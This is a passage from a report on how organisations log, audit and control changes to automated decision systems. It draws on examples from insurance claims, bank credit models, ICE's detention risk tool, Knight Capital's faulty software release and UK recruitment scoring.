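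In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, Phiri (2026) asks similar questions about a doctor who overrides a recommendation. Phiri believes that far fewer organisations can reconstruct such a decision than can show that an override took place, but gives no figures and has a record-keeping framework to promote. Royce Priem adds in a reply that what the doctor saw, and whether it was still possible to intervene, are facts that exist only at the moment of decision. An insurer might recover the model version from its change records, but if it did not capture what was on the handler's screen, nobody can recover that in November.

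### Choosing what to record

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) gives the fullest account of what such records should cover. Its approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts generally ask whether a public body followed a proper process, not whether it reached the right result. Officials must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. They may take advice, but they cannot hand the whole decision to someone else.

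Cobbe and colleagues do not want to impose these standards on private companies, but the questions suit an insurer too. The list of opened documents is some evidence of whether the handler considered the relevant information. The judgement recorded beforehand is the best evidence in the entry of whether the handler effectively left the decision to the software.

The framework from Cobbe and colleagues covers why the organisation commissioned the system, how developers built and tested the model, how staff use it, and what auditors later find. The entry for claim 20871 would not show that the insurer bought the software to reduce payouts, or that handlers must close 40 claims a day. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. For example, a log of only the handler's clicks could make the handler look responsible for a threshold that someone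 else chose.

They also insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from written procedure. Suppose the insurer's procedure tells handlers to read every document, so its software fills in "documents reviewed: yes" whenever a handler closes a claim. That entry reflects the procedure and doesn't show whether the handler read the documents.

Recording everything does not solve the problem, because investigators can have too much material to use. Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will examine them. This standard is sensible, but "proportionate" leaves an organisation plenty of room to record very little. The paper also does not test whether better records lead to better decisions. Such tests are rare in newer work too. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed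 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effect.

### Protecting entries from later changes

Once the householder complains, someone at the insurer may want to alter the log entry to make it look better. Cobbe and colleagues call for ways to verify the integrity of records but don't propose one. Computer security has well-established methods for doing this.

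Append-only storage lets staff add entries but not edit or delete them. A handler who makes a mistake adds a correction that refers to the original entry. The restriction stops casual tampering, although an administrator may be able to switch it off.

Chained hashes make tampering detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. The same record always produces the same fingerprint, and even a small change produces a different one. In a chain, each fingerprint is calculated from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together, so it depends on everything that came before. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose designers meant it to be impractical to find a second record with the same fingerprint. A toy version with ordinary arithmetic shows how the chain works, although anyone could forge it:

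fingerprint = remainder of (7 × previous fingerprint + amount paid) ÷ 997

| Entry | Amount paid | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,200 | 7 × 0 + 1,200 = 1,200 | 203 |
| 2 (claim 20871) | £0 | 7 × 203 + 0 = 1,421 | 424 |
| 3 | £850 | 7 × 424 + 850 = 3,818 | 827 |

If someone alters entry 2 to show a payment of £640, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 67 for that entry, but the stored fingerprint is 424. If the forger has replaced 424 with 67, entry 3 no longer matches, because its fingerprint should now be 322 and the log has 827. But a forger who can rewrite the whole log will also change 827 to 322, so the chain becomes 203, 67, 322 and every calculation is correct.

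The insurer can close this gap by sending the latest fingerprint to someone outside the claims department every evening. If an external custodian received 827 on 12 May, a log that now ends that day with 322 cannot be the original. The custodian needs only the number and never sees customer data. The custodian can also confirm that the entry existed by that evening, which is useful because an administrator may be able to reset the clock that produces the log's timestamps. Neither check works if the head of claims controls both the log and the deposited fingerprints.

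This protection begins only when the software writes the entry. If the handler gives a false reason, or the software logs "report opened" when the page failed to load, the chain preserves the false entry. A claim that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. To check completeness, the insurer needs an independent count. If it sent 1,000 decision letters in May and the log contains 985 decisions, 15 are missing. To check accuracy, it could compare a sample of entries with the document server's records of which files it sent to which handler. An intact chain is good evidence that nobody rewrote the log after the complaint, but it doesn't show how carefully the handler considered the claim.

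### The AI Act's rules on logs

The AI Act will require some logging, but its general rules cover little about the reviewer. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* has the same wording with the postponed dates, the first of which is 2 December 2027.

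Only remote biometric identification has a minimum list of contents. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For a credit score or a ranking of job applicants, Article 12 does not expressly require a record of what the reviewer opened, thought or decided. (The water-damage claim would fall outside these duties altogether, because Annex III covers insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies.)

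Article 19, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, for logs under their control. A bank that rents its credit software may not control all the logs, so it would be wise to settle access in the contract. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that EU financial services law requires.

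Six months is short for someone who has to discover a wrong decision before complaining about it. An employer that deletes its logs after six months could have nothing left when a rejected applicant asks in the seventh, though it would have to justify keeping a recruitment system's logs so briefly. The EU's July 2026 regulation allows the AI Office to order an operator of a system it supervises directly to retain data and documents needed to assess compliance, but such an order cannot recover logs the operator has already deleted.

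Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI system logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events. Voting on the draft closed on 11 February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. An earlier listing, iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version, which would leave providers less than six months before the duties begin.

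A companion European standard is meant to connect this international work to the Act. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. It has requirements for choosing which events to log, protecting the logs and helping deployers monitor the system. Its only separate clause on the people who review results is in the part on remote biometric identification, as in the Act. A provider could therefore comply with a detailed logging standard and still leave the bank with little evidence of what its loan officers did.

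### Clicks, codes and minutes

Even a complete log of a reviewer's actions doesn't show what the reviewer read or thought. In the example, the plumber's report was on the handler's screen for three minutes, during which the handler may have read it twice or answered the telephone. If the insurer starts counting opened documents, a handler can open them all in two seconds without reading any.

Short review times are just as ambiguous. A handler can properly refuse a duplicate claim in fifteen seconds, and an experienced one may spot a burst pipe from the first photograph. Someone who discussed the claim with the plumber yesterday needs little time on screen today. But review times can disprove an insurer's account of the process. If a handler decides 300 claims in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, the insurer cannot maintain that the handler read every plumber's report during that hour.

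Reason codes lose their meaning when handlers use them repeatedly. Code 14, "gradual damage", only repeats the software's reason for refusal. Mototsugu Shiraki, in another reply to Phiri's post, points out that a rationale containing only the conclusion is a label. A busy handler may also pick whichever code comes first in the menu. The insurer can detect the worst cases by comparing codes with files. For example, "gradual damage" entered for a stolen bicycle is unlikely to be a considered reason. Free text is harder to check than it used to be, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any decision in seconds.

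Many organisations require reasons for overrides but not for agreements, so the log contains the least information about the cases where most errors remain. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the reviewer overrode 395 recommendations and missed 200 errors, all among the 9,605 acceptances, for which the log would contain no reasons. If the organisation asked for reasons on a random 5% of acceptances, it would collect about 480 explanations, but only about ten would concern missed errors. It would learn more by sampling difficult cases more heavily, as long as it still chose some cases at random to find errors in those that looked easy.

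Staff also adapt to whatever managers measure (Goodhart's law). If the insurer questions every review shorter than 60 seconds, handlers will learn to leave files open for 61 seconds. A sudden cluster of reviews just above the limit would reveal this, but the insurer would no longer know how long its handlers need. Logging can also discourage staff from using the independent judgement it is supposed to demonstrate, as the on-screen warning in Poland's job centres may have done. An organisation that logs overrides more conspicuously than acceptances repeats part of that design.

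### The cost in privacy

A full log contains much private information. The entry for claim 20871 points to photographs of the inside of someone's home, and a log of disability claims would reveal people's illnesses. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could do harm if wrongly disclosed, especially to marginalised or vulnerable people, and may attract law enforcement or surveillance programmes. They recommend access controls, encryption and a record of who has looked at the logs.

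Permanent storage also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data that an organisation no longer needs. The organisation can keep the documents outside the chain and put only their fingerprints in it. It calculates each fingerprint with a secret random number so that nobody can guess the document's contents. When the retention period ends, the insurer can delete a photograph and its random number without breaking the chain. Until then, the fingerprint shows whether anyone has replaced the photograph.

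The log is also a minute-by-minute record of the handler's working day. A manager could use it to find people who never open the evidence, or to discipline someone for a slow afternoon. One paragraph of Article 26 requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. It does not address what managers may do with review times, though data protection and employment law may set limits.

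Handlers who expect punishment for slow reviews will hurry, which defeats the purpose of logging the reviews. It would be better to give managers figures for whole teams and let an audit unit see individual records under code numbers, identifying a handler only when there is a specific concern. This makes it slower to deal with someone who approves everything unread, but the delay seems acceptable because the alternative gives every handler a reason to adjust their pace to look good in the log.

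### Readings that combine several fields

Single figures from a log are easy to misread, but some combinations are informative, such as review time and case difficulty. Suppose two handlers each decide 80 simple claims and 20 difficult ones in six hours. The first spends 2 minutes on each simple claim and 10 on each difficult one, while the second spends 3.6 minutes on every claim. Their average times are the same, but only the first appears to respond to what is in the file. The insurer needs someone other than the handlers to grade the claims for difficulty, and should not rely on the software's confidence score instead, because the score can be high when the software is wrong.

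Override rates for individual reviewers are much more useful when the insurer assigns claims at random. Otherwise a handler with few overrides may have received the easy claims. Suppose 20 handlers each receive 500 random claims and override 4% of the recommendations on average. Chance alone would put nearly all of them between about 2% and 6%. A handler with two overrides, or 0.4%, is so far below that range that luck is a poor explanation. The comparison still doesn't show who is right, since the better and worse judges in the bail study overrode the software about equally often, but the insurer can use it to decide whose acceptances an independent panel should reassess first.

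When reviewers record a judgement before seeing the recommendation, the insurer can check what they opened between that judgement and any change of mind. If handlers switch to the software's answer in 60 claims but reopen the file in only five, the recommendation probably persuaded them more often than the evidence did. Some will have remembered a detail they had overlooked, as handler 31 may have done, so the insurer should soon ask a few handlers why they switched, while they can still recall the claim.

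The log is most useful when combined with a seeded-error test. Suppose the insurer plants 30 wrong recommendations that the plumber's report contradicts, and handlers miss 12 of them. If the log shows that handlers never opened the report in nine of those claims, the insurer should put the report on the first screen or give them time to open it. In the other three, handlers opened the report and still accepted the recommendation, so they may need training in how to read one.

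## How changes to the model are controlled

When an insurer trains its handlers to spot a model's mistakes, the training is useful only while the model keeps making them. A new version can be more accurate and still lead to more wrong decisions, because handlers don't yet know its faults. A sound change procedure therefore has to cover the handlers' work as well as the software, but the two most detailed legal regimes for model changes are mainly about the software.

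### A better model and worse decisions

The loan officers in the earlier example review 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. They catch 60% of the errors, partly because they have learned that the model makes mistakes about people who have worked abroad. The bank then installs a new model that gets 400 wrong. Half of those errors are of familiar kinds, and the officers still catch 60% of them. The other 200 are of new kinds, such as mistakes about people with several part-time jobs, and the officers catch only 25% of them.

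| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 400 |
| Errors caught | 300 | 170 |
| Errors missed | 200 | 230 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 95 | 96 |
| Wrong decisions left | 295 | 326 |
| Override rate | 3.95% | 2.66% |

The bank makes 31 more wrong decisions even though the model makes 100 fewer errors. The officers would have to catch about 40% of the unfamiliar errors to bring the number of wrong decisions back to what it was before the change. They may well reach that rate with practice, but until then more applicants will get wrong decisions than before.

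The override rate doesn't reveal the problem. It would have fallen to 3.36% even if the officers had kept catching 60% of all errors, so the actual fall to 2.66% looks like further improvement.

### A lower threshold with the same staff

An agency can also weaken review without changing the model. Suppose a benefits agency's software flags 500 claims a week for suspected undeclared income, and caseworkers have 5,000 minutes a week to review them, or ten minutes a claim. The agency then lowers the score at which the software flags a claim, and the number of flags rises to 1,000 a week. The caseworkers now have five minutes for each claim, although the rules for review have not changed.

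The extra claims have lower scores, so more of the flags are likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of the original 500 flags were wrong and 250 of the additional 500 are. If caseworkers catch 60% of wrong flags in ten minutes and 40% in five, the number they miss rises from 40 a week to 210. They would have missed 140 with ten minutes a claim, so the shorter review accounts for 70 of the 170 additional mistakes. The override rate still rises from 12% to 14% (leaving aside any overrides of correct flags), and the agency could present that as a sign of vigorous review.

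The lower threshold may still be worthwhile, because the software now flags 650 genuine cases instead of 400. But the agency should decide knowing that spending ten minutes reviewing each claim would take 10,000 staff minutes a week. It could hire more caseworkers, raise the threshold part of the way back, or accept weaker review and stop describing the review as unchanged.

### The procedure, step by step

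The agency should first record what the change is, who asked for it and why, when it takes effect, and how many flags and staff minutes it will involve. The record has to cover changes to thresholds, data feeds and screens as well as to the model. Otherwise the change from 500 flags to 1,000 might leave no trace except one altered number in a settings file.

Next, someone grades the change by importance, since a spelling correction on the screen doesn't need the same treatment as a new model. It makes more sense to grade by how many people would get a different recommendation and how much the reviewers' work would change than by the amount of altered code, because a change to the threshold alters so little code that it would get the lowest grade. The builders have a reason to choose a low grade, so someone outside their team should confirm the grade.

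The agency then tests the new version on held-back cases, meaning cases with known answers that the builders did not use to develop it. Overall accuracy is not enough, so the testers should also compare error rates for different groups of claimants and list any new kinds of mistake.

A side-by-side run supplements tests on old cases by comparing the two versions on incoming ones. The old version keeps making the recommendations, and nobody acts on the new version's scores. In the bank's example, the two models would disagree on 500 of the 10,000 cases, with the new one right in 300 and the old one right in 200. That is a net gain of 100, but before the switch reviewers most need to see the 200 cases where the old one would be right. Nobody yet knows the right answers for live cases, so an independent panel would have to judge a sample of the disagreements.

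The person who approves a new version should not have built it and should be able to reject it. That person needs the workload forecast as well as the accuracy figures, because an approver who saw only that the lower threshold catches 250 more genuine cases would have little reason to object.

Releasing a new version in stages limits the damage if the tests missed something. The agency might first use the new version on a random tenth of claims, so that it can compare override rates for the two versions in the same week and with the same caseworkers. But two claimants with identical circumstances may get different recommendations during this stage, so it should be short.

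The agency also needs to be able to return to the previous model. It has to keep that model together with the threshold, data feeds and screen used with it, decide in advance what would trigger a return, and rehearse the switch. Returning to the old model doesn't help people already affected by the faulty version, so someone must also find and reopen their cases.

Reviewers need retraining before the new version reaches them, ideally on cases where the two versions disagreed in the side-by-side run. A seeded-error test before and after the switch would show whether reviewers catch the new version's mistakes as well as they caught the old version's. The agency also starts a new override baseline by counting overrides separately for each version, and doesn't treat a rise or fall across the switch as evidence about its caseworkers.

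The full procedure is a lot of work for an organisation that updates its software every week. The organisation could run it only for the highest grades and bundle small changes into a monthly release, as long as somebody checks their combined effect.

### Plans the FDA reviews in advance

American rules for medical devices let a manufacturer obtain clearance for future changes together with the product. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out what a plan for these changes should contain when the device uses AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the application to sell the device. Afterwards the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each.

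A company that sells software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms might state in its plan that it will retrain the software every year on images from newer scanners, test it on a fixed set of scans, and release the new version only if it misses no more cancers than the current one. The Digital Medicine Society lists data management, retraining, performance evaluation and procedures for updating users among the critical elements of a plan. It adds that changes with a significant effect on safety or effectiveness may still need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the FDA's guidance explains when a new application is needed and includes a flowchart for deciding.

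The main advantage of this approach is that the manufacturer commits to a test before it knows the result, so it cannot wait until after retraining and choose a test that the new version happens to pass. Few manufacturers use such plans, though. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, found an authorised plan in 30 of the 295 AI devices that the FDA cleared that year. A research letter in JAMA Health Forum also found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not have one, and called this a "missed opportunity", as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. One possible reason is that a plan is only useful to a company that can predict what it will want to change.

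The plan binds the manufacturer. A hospital that receives an update can't tell from the notice whether its own radiologists still catch the software's misses, so it would have to test that itself. Decision support software that is exempt from device regulation is outside the scheme, so its developer can change the recommendations without a plan that the FDA has reviewed.

### Grading changes to banks' credit models

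Large European banks may use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and those estimates help determine how much capital each bank must hold. A lower risk estimate reduces the capital requirement, so a bank can save money by changing its model. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) therefore sorts changes by importance.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical rules for bank supervision, proposed a revision in its *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026). It sent the draft to the Commission on 30 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026), and the draft cannot apply until the Commission endorses it. The draft keeps the existing three categories but relies more on figures for risk-weighted exposure, which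 is the bank's lending adjusted for risk.

| What the bank must do | Fall in risk-weighted exposure | Example that qualifies whatever the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Get permission first | At least 15% for the loans the model covers, or 1.5% for the whole banking group | Replacing a simple linear model with a neural network |
| Give at least two months' notice | At least 5% for the loans the model covers | Making the validators' tests more lenient |
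| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Smaller or none | Making the validators' tests stricter |

Suppose a bank has €40 billion of risk-weighted exposure, of which €2 billion comes from loans under one model. A change that lowers the €2 billion to €1.8 billion reduces the model's total by 10% and the bank's by 0.5%, so it needs only two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object and reclassify it. A change that lowers the €2 billion to €1.68 billion, or by 16%, needs permission. The bank cannot avoid this by making the change in two steps of 8%, because the draft treats modifications of the same nature as one change. It makes an exception for modifications that take more than a year, if the bank notifies the supervisor of a phased plan. In case of doubt, the bank must choose the higher category.

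The draft also requires the bank's internal validators to assess the grade. The bank has to explain why it is making the change and whether the change corrects a known deficiency. Routine updates to borrowers' data don't count as changes, but recalibrating the model does, even if new data are the only reason.

The EBA wants fewer changes to need permission because the volume of requests has strained supervisors and delayed improvements. The delays matter because a bank that waits a year for approval keeps using the worse model. Changes to the methods for human overrides of the model's inputs or outputs would no longer automatically need permission. The bank would only have to give notice, unless the change crossed one of the thresholds. It would therefore not need permission to make it harder for staff to override a rating, provided that the change barely affected its capital requirement.

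The thresholds exist to protect the bank's solvency and do little for the applicant. If a new version ranks 3,000 nurses lower and 3,000 plumbers higher, total exposure may stay the same. A fundamental change in the ranking of borrowers needs permission, but each bank defines what counts as fundamental. Raising the lending cut-off from 600 to 620 is a matter of lending policy and probably isn't a change to the rating model.

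The FDA's plan works for changes that a company can foresee and test against a fixed standard. The bank rules also work for changes that nobody foresaw, because every change has to go into one of their categories. An agency or employer subject to neither could borrow from both by agreeing on a written test in advance for routine retraining and grading every other change. It would have to add its own measure of how changes affect reviewers.

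### Knight Capital's faulty release

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No person reviewed the individual orders, so the case is not evidence about automation bias. It is useful because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) documented step by step how the release procedure failed, in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

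Knight was preparing its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones, for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterwards. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, but it reused the order flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

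From 27 July, technicians installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a second technician to do so.

The staged release gave little protection, apparently because the exchange's programme began only on 1 August. The servers had received the code on different days, but they all received their first real orders with the flag on the same morning. Seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer registered that they were complete. The router produced more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

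Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Technicians then tried to reverse the change by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working. This left the old Power Peg code on those servers too, and orders with the flag triggered it there as well. Going back to the old software was not enough because incoming orders now carried that flag, which none had done before the change.

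The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the events. That seems right, but Knight had also had a warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data after a disaster-recovery exercise. Knight fixed that fault but did not examine more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders. In its compliance reviews, it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

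A firm notices a trading loss of this size within minutes. If a benefits agency left an old threshold on one server in eight, about an eighth of claimants might get the wrong recommendation for months, because each caseworker would see only a slightly odd mixture of flags. Checking which version is running on every server takes little effort, and it is more necessary where mistakes are hard to notice.

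### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

Knight's failure was an accident, but US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) changed its detention tool deliberately, and the change worked as intended. ICE officers decide whether to hold the people they arrest while deportation cases continue. In 2013 the agency began using a tool that scored each person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, and recommended release, release on bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation around 2015, according to the complaint that Judge Hellerstein summarised in *Velesaca v. Wolf*. It removed the release recommendation in June 2017.

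ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, openly said it had made the change to match an executive order from President Trump. Officers learned of it in a broadcast email. NYCLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020), a filing by civil liberties lawyers for the detainees, adds that ICE seems to have altered the scoring as well. Previously, people who had entered the country unlawfully received 14 risk points for their manner of entry if they came after 2014, one if their entry date was unknown, and none if they came earlier. After the change, all three groups apparently received 14, and a total of 10 was enough for "high risk".

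In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions before and after the change. Releases, including those on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The drop was sudden, so a gradual hardening of officers' attitudes does not explain it well. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten and referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain. When they ordered release against the tool's recommendation, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

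If the officers had been independent, most of the people they would have released before the change should still have been released, but about half were not. Hausman suggests that the officers' place in a hierarchy may explain this, since they answer to supervisors, unlike judges in bail cases. Officers might also have read the change as an instruction from above, and it more or less was one. The study cannot separate the effect of the new scoring from that of the missing recommendation.

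The change would also have distorted any count of overrides. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Once the tool stopped recommending release, the most common kind of override became impossible. The overall override rate could then fall sharply, making the tool appear to have improved.

Factors other than the software also had an influence. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) describes the June change as formalising a no-release policy, which suggests that practice was already moving towards one. Detention figures changed much more in the New York office than nationally. Of the people the tool rated low-risk on both scales, the office detained 53% without bond before the change and 96% afterwards, according to Hausman's evidence in the court case. ICE denied having such a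 policy, saying that officers considered each person individually and that most of those it arrested had convictions or pending charges.

Hellerstein did not accept this, and in March 2020 he barred the New York office from using practices stricter than those before June 2017. That November an ICE official testified that the office still used the altered tool and took its recommendation into account. The official said that the only change was a new worksheet on which officers wrote their reasons, and that nobody was assigned to review the completed worksheets. The case ended in a settlement that promises a fair release assessment to people ICE arrests, according to the Bronx Times article *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice*.

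Most steps in a change procedure would not have prevented this. ICE told its officers about the change, and any internal approver would have worked for the leaders who wanted it. Hausman suggests that agencies make policy changes through software as transparently as they make other policy changes, which seems a minimum requirement for a public body. Removing one of the recommendations a tool can give should be placed in the highest grade of change, and lawyers for the people affected should be told before it takes effect.

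*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) examines 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. It describes officials adding, deleting and reweighting risk factors so that officers would disagree with the tool less often. Disagreement did decline, but the lower override rate shows only that the tool had moved towards the officers' preferences, which were for more detention. A bank that retrains its model on its officers' overrides may likewise see fewer overrides only because the model has moved towards the officers' preferences.

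Officers' disagreement rates also changed while the software version stayed the same. They fell from 30% to a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, and rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. An organisation that restarts its baseline after a model change therefore needs several months of data, or two versions running at once, before it can attribute a difference to the new model.

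### Changes that the user does not make

ICE decided on its own changes, but an insurer that rents a language model may find that its recommendations have shifted without its staff changing anything. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, discussed this with American state regulators in August 2026, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Imsirovic said that a modern system may include the prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the information it retrieves, its memory, its tools and its permissions. Approving the model may therefore not be the same as approving the system in use.

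In the water-damage example, a manager at the insurer might add an instruction to the prompt to look closely for corrosion, and refusals would go up. Because the instruction is in ordinary English, the manager may not think of it as changing the model. The insurer might also connect the model to a database of past repairs, and the model could then mistake a burst pipe for a slow leak because the house had one before. Handlers who learned to check the plumber's report would not be in the habit of checking the database.

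Giving software wider permissions can remove human review without changing its recommendations. If software that used to propose payments is now allowed to issue those below £500, the handler sees them only after the money has gone. An accuracy test would not detect this change. Vendors can also make such changes, as Anthropic did when it stopped requiring manual approval by default in its coding agent.

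Imsirovic cited research by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with the Bank of England on more than 177,000 tools for AI agents. Over 16 months, the share of usage involving tools that change something in an outside system grew from about a quarter to 65%. The number of servers able to execute payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. In separate tests on simulated cyberattacks, the institute allowed the same models ten times as much computation, and their performance improved by 59% without any retraining. The 59% figure can't be applied to insurance claims, but the tests show that a model's behaviour can change while its version number stays the same.

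This evidence shows what can change, not how often vendors alter a model without telling customers. An insurer can check for unannounced changes by running the same 400 old claims through the system every week. Language models vary a little from run to run, so suppose about four answers normally differ. If 30 differ one Monday, something has changed, and the insurer can review those 30 claims before handlers see many like them. Total accuracy might not reveal the change, since 15 answers could have improved and 15 got worse. A set of 400 would probably miss a change that affects one claim in a thousand, so it should include plenty of the difficult types of claim.

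A contract can make this easier. The insurer could ask for a fixed model version for a stated period, advance notice of updates, and a chance to test the new version while the old one still runs. It could also ask for a record of which version answered each request, and the right to leave if an update fails its tests. Imsirovic told the regulators that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than controls the insurer can put in place itself. A small insurer has little leverage over a large vendor, and even a good contract won't keep an old version available forever.

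Notice of a model change is also of little use to an insurer with no plan for responding. Imsirovic recommended deciding in advance which changes should lead to a new round of testing. Few companies seem to have written such a plan. When Imsirovic asks insurers how they govern AI, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, and most of the answers are given in conversation, with little supporting documentation. An insurer that relies on a human in the loop should at least tell its handlers when the vendor has changed the model, because otherwise they will keep looking for the old model's mistakes.

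## How regulators examine these controls

If an insurer says only that "a human is in the loop", its regulator cannot tell whether that person ever corrects the software. Regulators in the UK, the EU and the United States have begun to ask for more. The UK's data protection regulator looked at how hiring managers treated real candidates and found that many rejections had no meaningful human involvement. Most other examinations still rely on policies and written answers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends measuring how well reviewers catch wrong outputs, but leaves this to the institutions.

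### Rejected candidates in UK recruitment

The ICO's 2026 recruitment review covers employers that use "fit" scores. The software scores a candidate's written application or skills test, using weights the recruiter has set for qualities such as adaptability. Hiring managers usually see the scores on a dashboard and choose by hand who goes through to the next stage. Most employers called this decision support, mainly because a manager made the selection.

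The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. This meant that the software alone might decide to reject a candidate, even though a person made the decision for successful ones. Employers could not consistently show how they had reduced the risk that managers with many applications would rely too heavily on the scores.

The ICO illustrates this with a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person made each one.

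An employer that looks only at averages could easily miss this. Suppose 500 people apply for 20 interview places, and the software in effect recommends interviewing the greens and rejecting the reds.

| Score | Candidates | Average time on each | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | 8 minutes | 40 rejected |
| Amber | 140 | 2 minutes | No clear recommendation |
| Red | 300 | 5 seconds | 0 |

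The manager spends an average of 94 seconds on each candidate and overrides 40 of the 360 clear recommendations, or 11%. All 40 overrides are of green candidates whom the manager had to turn down because there were only 20 places, and no red candidate had a realistic chance of an interview. The overall figures look respectable, but the employer would see the problem if it broke down the times and overrides by colour.

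The ICO lets employers choose between meaningful involvement for every candidate and the safeguards for automated decisions, and the choice depends partly on staff time. In the example, giving each red candidate eight minutes would take 40 hours. If the employer openly automated those rejections and 5% of the candidates contested them, 15 reviews would take two hours. This would also be more honest than giving each candidate a five-second glance. But it would help only the candidates who suspect a mistake, and someone whose answer the software misread may have no reason to suspect one.

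The ICO also describes a process that it accepts as meaningful human involvement. A recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and answers, has other material such as CVs, and weighs the tool's recommendation before deciding. This description doesn't show how many wrong scores the recruiter would catch, and the ICO's findings on human involvement don't measure that for any employer. The ICO could conclude that nobody had considered the red candidates without such a measure, but it would need one to say whether managers who read the files make better decisions than the software.

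Some responsibility lies with the companies that build the tools. The ICO noted in an earlier report that many developers did not design or market their scores for making decisions, but it now finds employers using the scores that way. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Zinc sells services to recruiters, so the figure is only a rough guide. The ICO expects developers to review their tools' design and marketing. One simple design change could be to show candidates in random order, because managers may stop before they reach candidates rated red if the dashboard lists those rated green first.

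When the ICO published these findings, its new guidance on automated decisions and profiling was a draft open for consultation, and it had not yet issued separate guidance on recruitment. Employers have no reason to wait for the final version, because the test of meaningful human involvement is already in force under Article 22A of the UK GDPR.

### The European checklist

The EDPS has gone furthest in recommending actual tests. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is for EU institutions that want to assess their own oversight. The EDPS states that it did not design the checklist as a formal compliance assessment tool, so an institution's answers do not by themselves establish whether it complies with the law.

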